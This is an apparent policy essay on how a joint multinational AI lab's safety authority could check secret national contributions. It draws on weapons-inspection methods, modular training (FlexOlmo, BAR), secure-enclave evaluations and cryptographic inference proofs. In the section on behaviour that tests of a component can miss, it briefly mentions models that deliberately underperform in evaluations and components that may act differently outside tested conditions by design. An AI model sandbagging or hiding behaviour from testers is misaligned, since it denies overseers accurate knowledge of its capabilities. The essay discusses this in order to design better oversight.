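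Suppose inspectors suspect that a pesticide factory has made nerve agent. The company may remove papers, cover equipment and log off its computers. It may ask the inspectors to choose a limited number of rooms at random instead of entering all of them. It may also restrict sample analysis to checking for chemicals listed in the convention or their breakdown products. The inspectors can learn that a drain contained no trace of nerve agent without learning which solvent the company uses for its best-selling pesticide.

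If the company refuses to open one room, the host government must make every reasonable effort to settle the suspicion another way. It might offer delivery records, a sample from the room's ventilation, or a brief look by a single inspector. This duty matters more than the list of things the host may cover, because it bars the government from citing secrecy and leaving the question unanswered.

The IAEA has a similar arrangement under the Additional Protocol, which many states have signed to give its inspectors wider access. Inspectors who are already at a nuclear site can usually go anywhere on it within two hours, and otherwise they give 24 hours' notice. A state that wants to manage inspectors' access must declare beforehand what it will restrict and why. Under the preamble to Britain's protocol, published by the UK Government (2024), the IAEA must take every precaution to protect industrial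 secrets and inspect no more than its purpose requires.

Brazil tested these limits in 2004, although it had not signed the protocol. It had put panels around the centrifuges at its Resende plant, and after months of argument the IAEA accepted an arrangement that let inspectors see the pipes and valves but not the centrifuges themselves.

Managed access fails when the host's alternative does not answer the inspectors' question. Durst and colleagues write that if an operator conceals too much, the IAEA may be unable to reach a conclusion and can take the matter to its Board of Governors. Usually the two sides clarify the terms and the inspectors come back, but the delay gives the host more time to remove evidence. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, no state requested a challenge inspection in the first 25 years, so nobody knows how well a determined host could use the rules to stall. The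 method also depends on the inspectors' skill, since they have to judge on the spot whether a ventilation sample is as good as a look inside the room.

### Information barriers

Sometimes even a partial view would reveal too much. An inspector with a good detector could work out some of a nuclear warhead's design from its radiation. An information barrier is equipment that measures a secret object and shows the inspector only a yes or no.

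The United States, Russia and the IAEA began the Trilateral Initiative in 1996 to verify plutonium from dismantled weapons while it was still in secret shapes. They settled on three questions:

- Does the container hold plutonium?
- Is the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 below 0.1, as it is in weapons-grade material?
- Is the mass of plutonium above an agreed threshold?

A gamma-ray detector and a neutron counter sent their readings to a computer inside a shielded enclosure, and the inspector saw only a light for each question. Three green lights showed that the container held at least the agreed amount of weapons-grade plutonium, but not that the plutonium had come from a warhead.

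When the initiative ended in 2002, the partners considered the method workable and had drafted a model legal agreement, but neither country had placed any plutonium under the agreement. In 2009 Russian engineers demonstrated a prototype developed from the project. The prototype could also run in an open mode, in which inspectors saw all the data from an unclassified sample and could check that the lights showed the correct result.

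Britain and Norway started their own project in 2007 to find out whether a country without nuclear weapons could take part in such inspections without learning how to make one. In a 2009 exercise in Norway they swapped roles, with the Norwegians playing the nuclear power and the British playing the inspectors. The mock weapon contained cobalt-60, a radioactive metal that gives off gamma rays at two well-known energies, and the barrier the two countries had designed together checked for those energies. The exercise suggested that managed access and simple equipment could let inspectors follow an object through its dismantling without seeing inside it. A green light confirmed only that the container held cobalt, so the inspectors still had to accept the host's word that the object was a weapon.

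Both sides also have to trust the equipment. The inspector worries that the host has rigged it to show green whatever it measures, and the host worries that the inspector has hidden a memory chip or a transmitter in it. They can take the equipment apart together before the measurement. Afterwards it may contain traces of secret data, so the host will not let the inspector open it or take it home. The host cannot open it alone either, because the inspector would then have no reason to trust it next time.

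Joint design helps, as does buying simple parts that both sides can understand. Another safeguard is to build several identical units and let the inspector pick one for the measurement and others to take home unused and dismantle. Suppose there are ten units and the inspector dismantles one. The host's best plan is to rig five, which gives it a 5/10 × 5/9, or about 28 per cent, chance that the inspector uses a rigged unit and dismantles a sound one. If the inspector dismantles three, the host's best chance falls to about 13 per cent. These figures assume that dismantling always exposes the trick, which is optimistic when a unit contains modern microchips.

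### Comparing warheads without recording their secrets

An information barrier collects secret data and then hides it. *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) proposed a way to avoid collecting it. The idea comes from cryptography, where a zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

The inspector wants to know whether a warhead is identical to the template, a warhead that both sides accept as genuine. A beam of fast neutrons passes through each item to an array of detectors behind it. The detectors contain tiny liquid droplets, some of which turn into visible bubbles when neutrons strike them. Anyone can count the bubbles afterwards, so the measurement needs no electronics that one side might have rigged.

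On its own, the pattern of bubbles would be a rough picture of the warhead. The host therefore exposes the detectors to neutrons beforehand, giving each the number of bubbles needed to cancel out the picture.

For example, a single detector should total 5,000 counts. The true item gives 1,000, so the host secretly preloads about 4,000. The inspector sees a total of about 5,000 and cannot tell how many counts came from the item. These counts vary randomly, with a standard deviation equal to the square root of the expected total, here √5,000 or about 71. If the host substitutes an item that gives 1,400, the total rises to about 5,400. That excess of 400 is about 5.7 standard deviations, and chance alone would produce one that large less than once in 100 million tests.

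The preload must vary at random. If it were exactly 4,000 every time, only the item's counts would vary, with a standard deviation of √1,000, or about 32. An inspector who repeated the test could infer the secret 1,000 from the spread of the results. When the preload varies in the same way as the item's counts, the total has a standard deviation of about 71 regardless of how the 5,000 is split between the preload and the item.

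A dishonest host could try to preload only 3,600 for the substitute.

| Preload | Item | Expected total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | True | 5,000 | Match |
| 4,000 | Substitute | 5,400 | About 5.7 standard deviations too high |
| 3,600 | Substitute | 5,000 | False match |
| 3,600 | True | 4,600 | About 5.7 standard deviations too low |

To prevent this, the inspector waits until the host has preloaded the detectors, then assigns them to the items at random. With one template and one substitute, there is an even chance that both detectors end up behind the items they were meant for. If they are swapped, both results are wrong. Over ten rounds with fresh detectors, a cheating host has a 1 in 1,024 chance of escaping detection every time. An honest host is unaffected because its preloads are interchangeable.

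The inspector must never see a preloaded detector before use, since subtracting its count of 4,000 from the expected total of 5,000 would reveal the secret. A failed test also reveals information. If a genuine warhead is slightly misaligned, the totals will differ from 5,000 in a pattern that reflects its shape.

The method also depends on the template being genuine, since a fake template would match every identical fake. Glaser and his colleagues suggested that inspectors choose the template from a deployed missile, reasoning that a country is unlikely to put dummies on the missiles it relies on for deterrence.

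Their 2014 paper relied on computer simulations. Philippe and colleagues built a version and described it in *A Physical Zero-Knowledge Object-Comparison System for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (2016). It could distinguish different arrangements of metal cubes without revealing the arrangement when two matched. In 2018 Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian tested a related technique that uses gamma rays, with a foil of secret composition to disguise the signal. It detected when they replaced uranium with lead, a swap that an X-ray might miss. Neither experiment used a warhead, which is much larger and more complicated than either team's test objects.

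### Faults that nobody has described

These methods confirm a property that both sides defined in advance, such as enrichment below 20 per cent or a match with a template. But a safety reviewer often has to look for a fault that nobody has described yet. Durst and colleagues point out to designers that the IAEA does not check the quality of a plant's design or construction. A centrifuge hall could pass every unannounced visit even if its casings were too weak to contain a broken rotor.

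Once someone has described a fault, a reviewer can often turn it into a yes-or-no question. Sealed equipment could have reported whether the edges of ITER's vacuum vessel sectors were within tolerance, without revealing how the manufacturer welded them. But it would not have flagged the cooling pipes that later cracked, because it would have measured only the edges. Sealed tests of AI models likewise cover only the questions their designers think of.

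Zero-knowledge comparison is a partial exception because it can detect a difference that nobody predicted, as long as the difference changes how many neutrons get through. Comparing a hundred sealed batteries this way would reveal one with a missing internal plate, but it would miss a dangerous design shared by all of them, because they would all match.

A project could therefore combine thorough review with comparison. A few cleared reviewers would examine one component completely, and the safety authority would then check only that each later copy matched it. The contributing state would have to show its design only once, to those reviewers. This would work for hardware made on a production line, but it would be little use for a component that exists only once or changes every few months.

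A reviewer could also try to find an unknown fault by asking many yes-or-no questions, but the answers would gradually reveal the secret. If an inspector could reset the mass threshold in the Trilateral Initiative's equipment at will, each answer would halve the range of possible masses, and ten would narrow it about a thousandfold. The host therefore insists on fixing the questions beforehand, but a safety reviewer usually needs the last answer to decide what to ask next.

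Visits are more likely to reveal unexpected problems, as Segrè's did at Oak Ridge. Even on a fixed route through a centrifuge hall, an inspector might notice a corroded or badly supported pipe. An information barrier would show only a red light. The cause might be a cracked part, a weak battery or a container a few centimetres out of place, and the reviewer could not tell which without seeing data the host had agreed to show nobody.

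## What a national component of an AI model would be

Most national components of a fighter or a fusion reactor are objects that a technician can identify and, with enough effort, remove. A state could also contribute objects to a joint AI lab, such as a building full of chips, but its most valuable contribution might be a file of numbers or a few pages of instructions. Once the partners had trained a model with that contribution, nobody could identify which part of the model came from that state.

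Developers usually train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) across a vast amount of text. In post-training, developers use worked examples and reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, to teach the model to follow instructions, solve problems and refuse dangerous requests.

### What a state could contribute

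| Component | What the owner would hide | What a safety reviewer needs | What outside testing can settle | What it cannot settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing sites and chips | Security arrangements, chip designs, spare capacity | Who can reach the weights, and which programs ran | Speed, and whether the software matches a signed record | Whether the chip itself has a flaw |
| Training data | The records and their sources | What dangerous or unreliable material they contain | Whether the trained model can answer particular questions | Everything the model learned from them |
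| Training methods and code | The order of the stages, the settings, what earns a reward | What behaviour the method encourages, and what went wrong in development | How one model trained this way performs | How the method will work on a larger model |
| Existing weights | The numbers themselves | A way to run the model and measure what happens inside it | Its score on chosen tests | How it behaves in conditions nobody tested |
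| Specialist modules | The module's weights and private data | Tests of the module alone and joined to others | Its effect in the combinations tested | Its effect in other combinations |
| Secret test sets | The questions and the marking scheme | Enough detail to judge whether the questions cover the danger | Whether a score is repeatable | Whether a pass means the model is safe |

A computing site most resembles the components of older programmes. Its owner can withdraw it by switching it off, and an inspector can walk through it. But the state that hosts the training has everyone's weights on its premises and could copy them far more easily than it could copy a reactor. Training data raise more familiar problems. A state may hold medical records that its privacy law forbids it to export, or intelligence reports received under the third-party rule.

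A state that already has a strong model could run it on its own computers and answer its partners' queries over a network. This would be close to black-box supply in the old sense. The partners would again learn something from using it, because they could train their own models on its answers. To build on the model itself, they would need its weights.

A test set is useful only while neither the model nor its developers have seen it. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found strong evidence that test questions had leaked into the training of about half of 31 models. A government's questions may also be sensitive in themselves, since a test of weapons knowledge reveals what the government's experts know and worry about. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing ways of testing companies' models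 protect the tester's secrets especially poorly.

### The value of a training method

Better training methods have contributed more to recent progress than larger numbers of chips. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026) that algorithmic progress had dominated recent growth in model capabilities. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports his statement that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set records, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

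Three earlier Claude models, 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own index of capabilities. Most of the difference came from later training. Anthropic did not run every test in the same way, so the gaps are approximate. Kaplan also called computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, so a state with many chips and ordinary methods could still contribute a good deal.

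Someone who understands a method can use it elsewhere without taking anything with them. Even with Khan's stolen centrifuge designs, Pakistan had to obtain unusual parts and learn to make the machines. But a partner that already had the chips could start using a better training method as soon as its programmers had written the code. It would be hard to prove that the partner had copied the method rather than found it independently.

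Companies already protect their methods for this reason. METR, which evaluates AI models, reviewed confidential evidence to assess how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that the reviewers had found most informative, saying that the information "could accelerate other AI developers".

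A reviewer who tests the method on a small model still has to read it. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many methods bring little benefit, or even do harm, in small training runs but become valuable in large ones. In his hypothetical example, a design makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a small run and four times as efficient in a run 100,000 times larger. A method's side effects could also grow with scale, so finding no harmful ones in a small model would be weak evidence that the full model has none.

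### Why contributions blend together

Each small step of training starts from the weights that the last one produced. Suppose a joint AI lab trains first on a batch of French text and then on a batch of Japanese text. If *w*₀ stands for the starting weights, the two steps are

*w*₁ = *w*₀ − *η F*(*w*₀)

*w*₂ = *w*₁ − *η J*(*w*₁)

Here *F* and *J* are the corrections calculated from the French and the Japanese text, and *η* is a small number that sets the size of each step. The Japanese correction depends on *w*₁, which already reflects the French text. If France later demanded its contribution back, the lab could not remove it by adding *η F*(*w*₀) to the final weights, because the Japanese correction would have been different without the French text. After many thousands of steps, the only sure way to remove the French contribution would be to train the model again without it.

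The same is true if a state supplies existing weights as the starting point, or a method that the lab uses throughout. This changes the bargaining that the older programmes relied on. Airbus could in principle take back a radio, and Korea took over two vacuum vessel sectors from Europe, but a state cannot withdraw, repair or replace its share of a blended model. The safety authority also has no separate part to test. It can examine what went in and how the finished model behaves, but it may be unable to trace a fault to any one contributor.

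### FlexOlmo

Some model designs keep the contributions separate. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia et al., 2025) describes one developed at the Allen Institute for AI, an American research institute, with several universities. The design is intended for hospitals and companies that cannot share their data, but states with private data could also use it.

FlexOlmo is a mixture of experts. Each layer of the model contains several modules side by side, and a small component called a router chooses which of them will process each token. The owners of the data build it as follows:

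1. Everyone starts from the same public model. The team trained one with 7 billion weights on a trillion tokens of web text, which took 512 Nvidia H100 chips three days.
2. Each owner copies the public model and adds a new module beside the original one in every layer. It freezes the original module and the layers that relate the words of a text to one another, and trains only the new module, on 50 billion tokens of its own data.
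3. The owner also produces a list of numbers that describes the kind of text its module suits.
4. The lab puts all the modules into one model. For each token, the router compares the text with every description and picks the four modules that match best.
5. If an owner withdraws, the lab deletes that owner's module and description. The rest of the model needs no further training.

For an input *x*, each layer's modules together produce

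*y* = Σ *pᵢ Mᵢ*(*x*)

where *Mᵢ*(*x*) is the output of module *i*, *pᵢ* is the share that the router gives it, and the sum runs over the four chosen modules. A deleted module drops out of the sum, and the shared layers contain no trace of its owner's data because the owner never changed them.

The modules fit together because each was trained to work with the same frozen public model. In a small four-module version, leaving out this coordinated training lowered the average test score from 46.7 to 38.8.

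The full model combined the public module with seven others, which the team trained separately on news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational text, mathematics and Reddit posts. It has 37 billion weights and uses about 20 billion of them for each token. Across 31 tasks, its average score was 52.4, against 42.4 for the public model alone. Shi and colleagues report an average gain of 41 per cent, although the full model's average is only 24 per cent higher than the public model's. The improvement was greatest in mathematics, where the score rose from 8.2 to 48.5.

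Keeping the data apart reduced performance slightly. The four-module version scored 47.8. A conventional model with access to all the data scored 46.3 with the same amount of computing and 51.5 with twice as much. Withdrawing a module also worked. When the team deleted the news module, the model became worse at writing news and changed little on other tasks.

A module might still reveal its owner's data. To test this, the team gave the model the first 32 tokens of each of 10,000 documents from the mathematics data to see whether it could reproduce the rest. With ten attempts per document, FlexOlmo reproduced 0.7 per cent of the documents almost exactly. A public model that had never seen the data reproduced 0.1 per cent, because some texts are easy to guess. Leakage at FlexOlmo's rate might be tolerable for textbooks but not for intelligence reports. Shi and colleagues recommend that owners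 of sensitive data use a training method with a formal privacy guarantee.

The experiment only imitated a partnership between secretive owners, because one team held all the data, much of it from public sources. The design also protects an owner's data better than its weights or methods, since each owner hands over its module's weights and all of them follow a common recipe. A partner could keep a copy of a module after its owner withdrew it.

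### Later work on separate modules

FlexOlmo covers pretraining, but models learn much of their behaviour in post-training. Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026), in *Train Separately, Merge Together*, found that freezing the shared layers works badly at that stage. They think this is because pretraining mainly adds knowledge, which the modules can hold, whereas post-training changes how the whole model behaves.

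Their method, called BAR, therefore lets each contributor change more of the shared layers as training proceeds, and all of those layers during reinforcement learning. The lab then averages the contributors' versions of the layers. They tested BAR on a 7-billion-weight model with new modules for mathematics, code, safety and software tool use. The combined model scored 49.1 on average, close to the 50.5 scored by a model retrained from an earlier stage on all the data together.

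Averaging the shared layers blends the contributions again. If the owner of the mathematics module withdrew, deleting the module would leave that owner's influence in the shared layers. If the lab had kept each owner's version of those layers separately, it could recalculate the average without the withdrawn version and then retrain the router.

Withdrawing a module can also make the model less safe. The combined model scored 74.9 on tests such as refusing harmful requests before the team added the safety module, and 94.0 afterward. A state that withdrew such a module would leave its partners with a more dangerous model, even if all the other modules were unchanged. A joint AI lab should therefore retest the whole model after each withdrawal.

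### Testing inside sealed hardware

An information barrier protects the owner of a warhead from the inspector. A test of an AI model often has to protect both sides, because the owner wants to hide the weights and the tester wants to hide the questions. They can run the test in a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer that even the computer's operator cannot read. Trask and colleagues describe the procedure:

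1. The two sides agree to run a test, and one of them starts an enclave in a data centre. The chip encrypts the enclave's memory with a new key, which it destroys when the enclave shuts down.
2. The chip calculates a hash of the software it has loaded. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. The chip signs the hash with a secret key built in at the factory, a process called attestation.
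3. Each side checks the signature and compares the hash with one calculated from the published source code. If they match, it knows which software will handle its secrets.
4. The owner sends in the weights and the tester sends in the questions, both encrypted. The enclave runs only code that both have approved.
5. Summary scores go to the tester, and the enclave shuts down.

The code may also contain trade secrets. Each side can hide parts of its code, and the enclave then checks that the hidden parts use only approved operations, none of which can send data outside.

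*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) added a public record. Its enclave signs a statement linking the hashes of the model and the test to the result. A user can later check that the model answering a question is the one that passed. A safety authority could use such a record to confirm that the lab had not replaced a component after its review.

Two trials have involved real organizations. In 2024, staff from Anthropic and Britain's AI Safety Institute tried the method with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops the software. As harmless stand-ins, they used GPT-2, which is an old public model, and five rows of biology data. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the exercise took 28 minutes. The computation took just over one minute, and the participants spent the rest of the time agreeing on what to run.

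The 2026 trial protected real secrets. Google DeepMind supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of its smaller models. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the auditing institute AVERI tested the model with unpublished questions from the industry group MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute then used its own questions. The testers did not see the weights, and Google DeepMind did not see the questions or the answers. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) expect the method to be particularly useful for cybersecurity tests and government bodies.

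The protection depends on the chip maker not helping the data centre's operator, because together they could read everything. In the 2026 trial, Google both owned the model and ran the data centre, so the testers relied on the chip makers not to help Google. The main makers of such chips, AMD, Intel and Nvidia, are all American. A joint AI lab cannot easily avoid them, but a member state that feared the United States might not trust them with its weights. Researchers have also found technical attacks on several kinds of enclave.

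The cost depends heavily on the hardware. Schnabl and colleagues ran a compressed 8-billion-weight model in an enclave limited to ordinary processors. Running the model this way cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $2.61 on similar processors without an enclave and $0.12 on a graphics chip, which AI companies normally use. Newer graphics chips support enclaves themselves, and Trask and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that this slows them by less than 5 per cent. Model size is a greater obstacle. The 2026 trial used a single H100, but the largest models need many chips working together.

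A reviewer may also want to measure the model's internal values as it answers questions, or change those values to see how the answers change. Trask and colleagues note that evaluators often need the weights for such work. An enclave holds the weights and could run these tests, but the results would reveal more about how the model works, so the owner might refuse to approve them.

### Cryptographic proofs

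A cryptographic proof can confirm which model produced an answer without relying on a chip maker. The model's owner first publishes a commitment, a file that fixes the weights without revealing them. The owner then attaches a proof to each answer, and anyone can check that the committed weights produced that answer. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes such a system, FlashProve, which could expose a provider that secretly substituted another model.

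These proofs were impractical until recently. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) reported that the best of them still had an overhead of thousands of times compared with running the model, based on a result from 2024. In November, Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* an overhead of less than a hundred times on a much larger model.

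Other systems produce proofs about training. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) covers training in general, and *VeriLoRA* (2025) covers fine-tuning, a shorter round of training that adapts an existing model. Some newer checks need much less computation but give weaker guarantees. *TensorCommitments* (2026) describes one, and *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes another and compares it with an older system called zkLLM.

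| System | What it checks | Model size (weights) | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve (Pogorelec) | Which model answered | 400 billion, 17 billion used per token | 72 to 94 times normal running; 17 seconds to check a 1,024-token request |
| zkLLM (*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*) | Which model answered | 7 billion | 388 seconds to prove; 2.4 seconds to check |
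| *TensorCommitments* | Which model answered, with a lighter check | 13 billion | About 1 per cent added to normal running |
| *zkLLMPoT* | Training | 0.125 to 13 billion | 16 to 131 seconds for each 512-token challenge |
| *VeriLoRA* | Fine-tuning | 3 to 13 billion | 122 to 249 seconds to prove; about 2,600 to 3,900 gigabytes of memory |

FlashProve handles about 110 tokens a second on one H100, so a lab could practically prove a safety test but not everything the model does. Proving 10,000 requests of 1,024 tokens each would take one chip about 26 hours. Proving all of a heavily used model's answers would take dozens of times as many chips as running the model.

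The lighter checks would suit everyday use, but some reveal part of what the owner wants to hide. One method, which its developers compared with zkLLM, includes a few of the model's weights in every proof. That may not matter for one proof, but a state might object to thousands. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) uses compact fingerprints of the model's internal values, which can detect an unauthorized change to the model.

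FlashProve is still a prototype. Its developers proved the protocol's main properties in the proof-checking language Lean, but they do not guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the working code agree exactly. Even a perfect FlashProve proof would show only that a particular model gave a particular answer. Once reviewers have examined a model, such a proof can confirm that the lab is still using it, much as a zero-knowledge comparison can match a later warhead to a template.

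### Behaviour that tests of a component can miss

Suppose a national component gives safe answers to all 3,000 questions in a sealed test, and the questions were chosen at random from the uses the lab expects. A component that gave dangerous answers to a fraction *p* of such questions would pass with probability (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰, which is about 5 per cent for *p* = 1/1,000. The safety authority could therefore be fairly confident that the true rate was below one in a thousand. If users asked the model a million questions a day, a rate below that limit could still mean several hundred dangerous answers daily.

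The calculation applies only to questions like those in the test. A component might behave differently in other situations, by accident or by design, and passing the chosen tests does not rule out such hidden behaviour. Schnabl and colleagues also mention models that deliberately underperform during evaluations. Engineers who test a battery know from physics which conditions to vary, such as temperature and load, but nobody has a comparably complete list for a large AI model.

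Testing each part separately can also miss abilities that only the combination has. On a group of nine multiple-choice tests, all seven of FlexOlmo's separately trained specialists did worse than the public model, which scored 68.7. Adding the specialists to the public model raised the score to 70.8. Dangerous abilities could emerge in the same way, for example if one module had specialist knowledge it could not apply and another was good at planning but lacked that knowledge.

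Morrison and colleagues recorded a much larger change in the other direction. Their safety specialist model scored 94.6 on the safety tests, but averaging the weights of separately trained models produced a model that scored 9.1. Any test would have caught this failure, since the averaged model could do almost nothing else either. BAR's combined model, which kept the modules separate, scored 94.0, so how the lab joins the parts can matter as much as the parts themselves.

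Making modules withdrawable gives the safety authority more versions of the model to test. If the lab can include or leave out each of seven modules, there are 2⁷ = 128 possible versions. The authority could test all of them briefly or a few of them thoroughly. It would do better to approve a short list of combinations and forbid the rest.

Reviewers can learn more from records of how developers trained a component, including what they rewarded, which failures they saw and what they changed in response. These records would help the authority choose its tests, but they would also describe the training method, which is probably what the contributing state most wants to hide.

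## Access rules for a joint AI lab's safety authority

A joint AI lab has to decide who may read a component's training records, and on what terms, before any member supplies the component. Some European governments may soon have to write such terms.

### Joint AI projects in 2026

On 2 December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) with the European Commission. They will pool public computing capacity and private investment to create a research laboratory, according to *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), a French presidential press release. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) reports that the lab will be a non-profit with €800 million in private commitments over five years. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports initial funding of more than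 €1 billion and an expected start on frontier models, meaning the most capable ones, in the second quarter of 2027.

Computing time and money are the easiest resources to pool, because a partner can use a supercomputer without learning how its owner trains models. Other European projects share much the same resources. In July the EU invited bids for seven "gigafactories", large computing centres for training AI (Euronews, *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies*, 2026). In September, 19 EU countries started an industrial AI programme worth more than €10 billion (Krempl, *Europe's billion-euro offensive*, 2026). Access becomes a problem when a member contributes its own model, data set or training method.

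Also in September, leaders of 21 countries and the Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). On 9 November, nine governments and nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral AI, signed a declaration in Paris (Government of the Netherlands, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). The signatories agreed to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standard format, and the developers agreed to support independent evaluation where appropriate and proportionate to the risk.

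The declaration does not specify who decides which findings are sensitive. The state supplying a national component would surely claim that right. Only three of EFAI's seven founding states (Finland, France and the Netherlands) signed the declaration, so it could not serve as the lab's common rule. The developers also promised mechanisms to shut a model down during training and internal use. A safety authority would want that power so that it could stop a component before anyone understood what was wrong with it.

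### What three proposals say about secrecy

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a memo hosted by Oxford University, proposes a partnership of "bridge powers", countries with real strengths in AI that are too small to keep up with the United States and China alone. Members could contribute money, computing, data or staff, and receive licences and access in proportion. Any agreement would have to protect the intellectual property members already had and provide for sharing what they developed together, including industrial secrets.

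The memo also notes that leading AI developers rely mainly on trade secrets rather than patents. Much of what a member brought would therefore be background confidential information. ITER's treaty has an exception for such information when a regulator requires it, but Abecassis and colleagues propose no such exception, no safety authority that could invoke one, and no rule for examining a member's component.

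Some proponents of pooling AI resources favour federated learning, in which each country's computing centre does part of the training and keeps full control of its own data. They present this as a way to share resources without giving up sovereignty, and cite a French and British collaboration on it. It would hinder a safety reviewer, who would have to negotiate with each country separately to see the data used to train the model.

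*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), written for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, covers oversight in much more detail. It proposes a European institution modelled partly on the physics laboratory CERN, with each research programme placed in one of two security tiers. Universities and companies could take part in lower-tier programmes, while in-house teams would do almost all the sensitive work in the upper tier. Only full members would have access to upper-tier models.

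A board of independent experts would help write the lab's safety rules and audit whether staff followed them. A board of government representatives would appoint those experts, approve the rules and make the most important decisions about scaling up and releasing models. Each country's voting power on the government board could depend partly on how much it had invested. A large contributor could therefore help decide whether its own component was safe enough, unless the lab barred it from voting.

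Petropoulos and colleagues treat secrecy as an exception that needs a security reason. Staff who hid information without one could have their programme closed, and a member that deliberately obstructed the mission could lose its vote, its access or its membership. But the chapters on governance and membership have no rule for a component that a member supplies and has a good reason to keep secret. Its secrecy might be treated as a legitimate exception or as obstruction, depending on who was judging.

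*A Joint International AI Lab* (Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy, 2025), written for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, draws on the example of Biosafety Level 4 laboratories, which handle the most dangerous pathogens. A published summary mentions protecting proprietary research parameters, preventing leaks and preparing for emergencies, but not components that a member developed at home and brought to the lab. The comparison favours disclosure to reviewers, since laboratory staff need to know which pathogen they are handling to choose their precautions.

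### When a state would rather withhold

A simple model shows how many reviewers a state might accept. All the numbers in it are invented. Suppose that membership of the lab is worth 100 to the state, staying out is worth 70, and a leak of its component would cost it 400. If review leads to a leak with probability *P*, joining is worth

100 − 400*P*

The state joins if this is at least 70, so it tolerates a leak probability of up to 30/400, or 7.5 per cent. If each of *n* readers independently leaks with probability 0.5 per cent, then

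*P* = 1 − 0.995^*n*

| Readers | Probability of a leak | Value of joining |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5% | 90 |
| 15 | 7.2% | 71 |
| 16 | 7.7% | 69 |
| 40 | 18.2% | 27 |

The limit is fifteen readers, including reviewers who have left, since they still know what they read. If five reviewers serve at a time and each stays for three years, twenty people will have read the file after twelve years, and the probability of a leak will be 9.5 per cent. A lab that wants to reassure its members should therefore consider how long reviewers stay as well as how many it employs.

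The formula also assumes that leaks come only from individuals. If the authority keeps the file on a server that has a 5 per cent chance of being hacked, the state can accept only five readers without the total risk passing 7.5 per cent. Reading the file on the owner's premises avoids the server risk, but the owner can then watch what the reviewers look at.

The calculation so far assumes that the state gains nothing from the review itself. Suppose that its component has a 10 per cent chance of containing a dangerous fault, that such a fault would cause the state a loss of 200, and that each reader independently has a 30 per cent chance of finding it in time. A review by *n* readers is then worth 20 × (1 − 0.7^*n*) to the state, and it would accept up to 26 readers rather than stay out.

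The state would prefer only four readers. The fourth adds about 2.1 in prevented accidents and about 2.0 in leak risk, while the fifth adds only 1.4 in prevented accidents. The partners would want more than four because an accident would harm them too, while a leak of someone else's secret might not. The state and its partners can therefore both want a review but disagree about how many readers it should have.

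A state may also be able to submit an older, weaker version of its component that contains no secrets. Suppose membership would then be worth 88. The state would offer its best version only if 100 − 400*P* were at least 88, which limits the leak probability to 3 per cent and the team to six readers. With seven readers, it would submit the weaker version and still appear to the authority to be cooperating fully, because it would join, answer every question and hand over complete records of that version.

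That outcome may be fine for safety, since a weaker component is often less dangerous, but it defeats the purpose of pooling the members' best work. Scaling each member's benefits to its contribution, as Abecassis and colleagues suggest, would help. If a member received only 76 for the weaker version, the limit would rise from six readers to twelve. The lab would have to measure a component's quality before rewarding the member, which sealed tests can do reasonably well.

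The value of staying out matters just as much. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, another proposal from the Canadian think tank, would allow very high-risk AI only inside an international joint lab, so a state that stayed out could not lawfully build such a system at home. If that reduced the value of staying out from 70 to 40, the state would tolerate a leak probability of 15 per cent and accept 32 readers. But a state that expected this pressure to join might refuse to sign the convention.

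### Four access rules compared

| Rule | Faults it can find | Whom the partners must trust | How a reluctant state might respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full access for a small international team with clearances | Unexpected faults, and dangers that arise between components the team has read | The team's competence and discretion | Veto reviewers, keep fewer records or submit a weaker component |
| Certification by reviewers from the owner's state | Unexpected faults inside the component | The owner's government and its reviewers | Choose sympathetic reviewers or certify only narrow claims |
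| Sealed testing that releases only results | Faults that somebody thought to test for | The test designers and the makers of the sealed hardware | Adjust the component until it passes |
| No integration without examination | None by itself; it depends on the examination | The authority's willingness to refuse a powerful member | Stay out, or make the lab dependent on the component before the decision |

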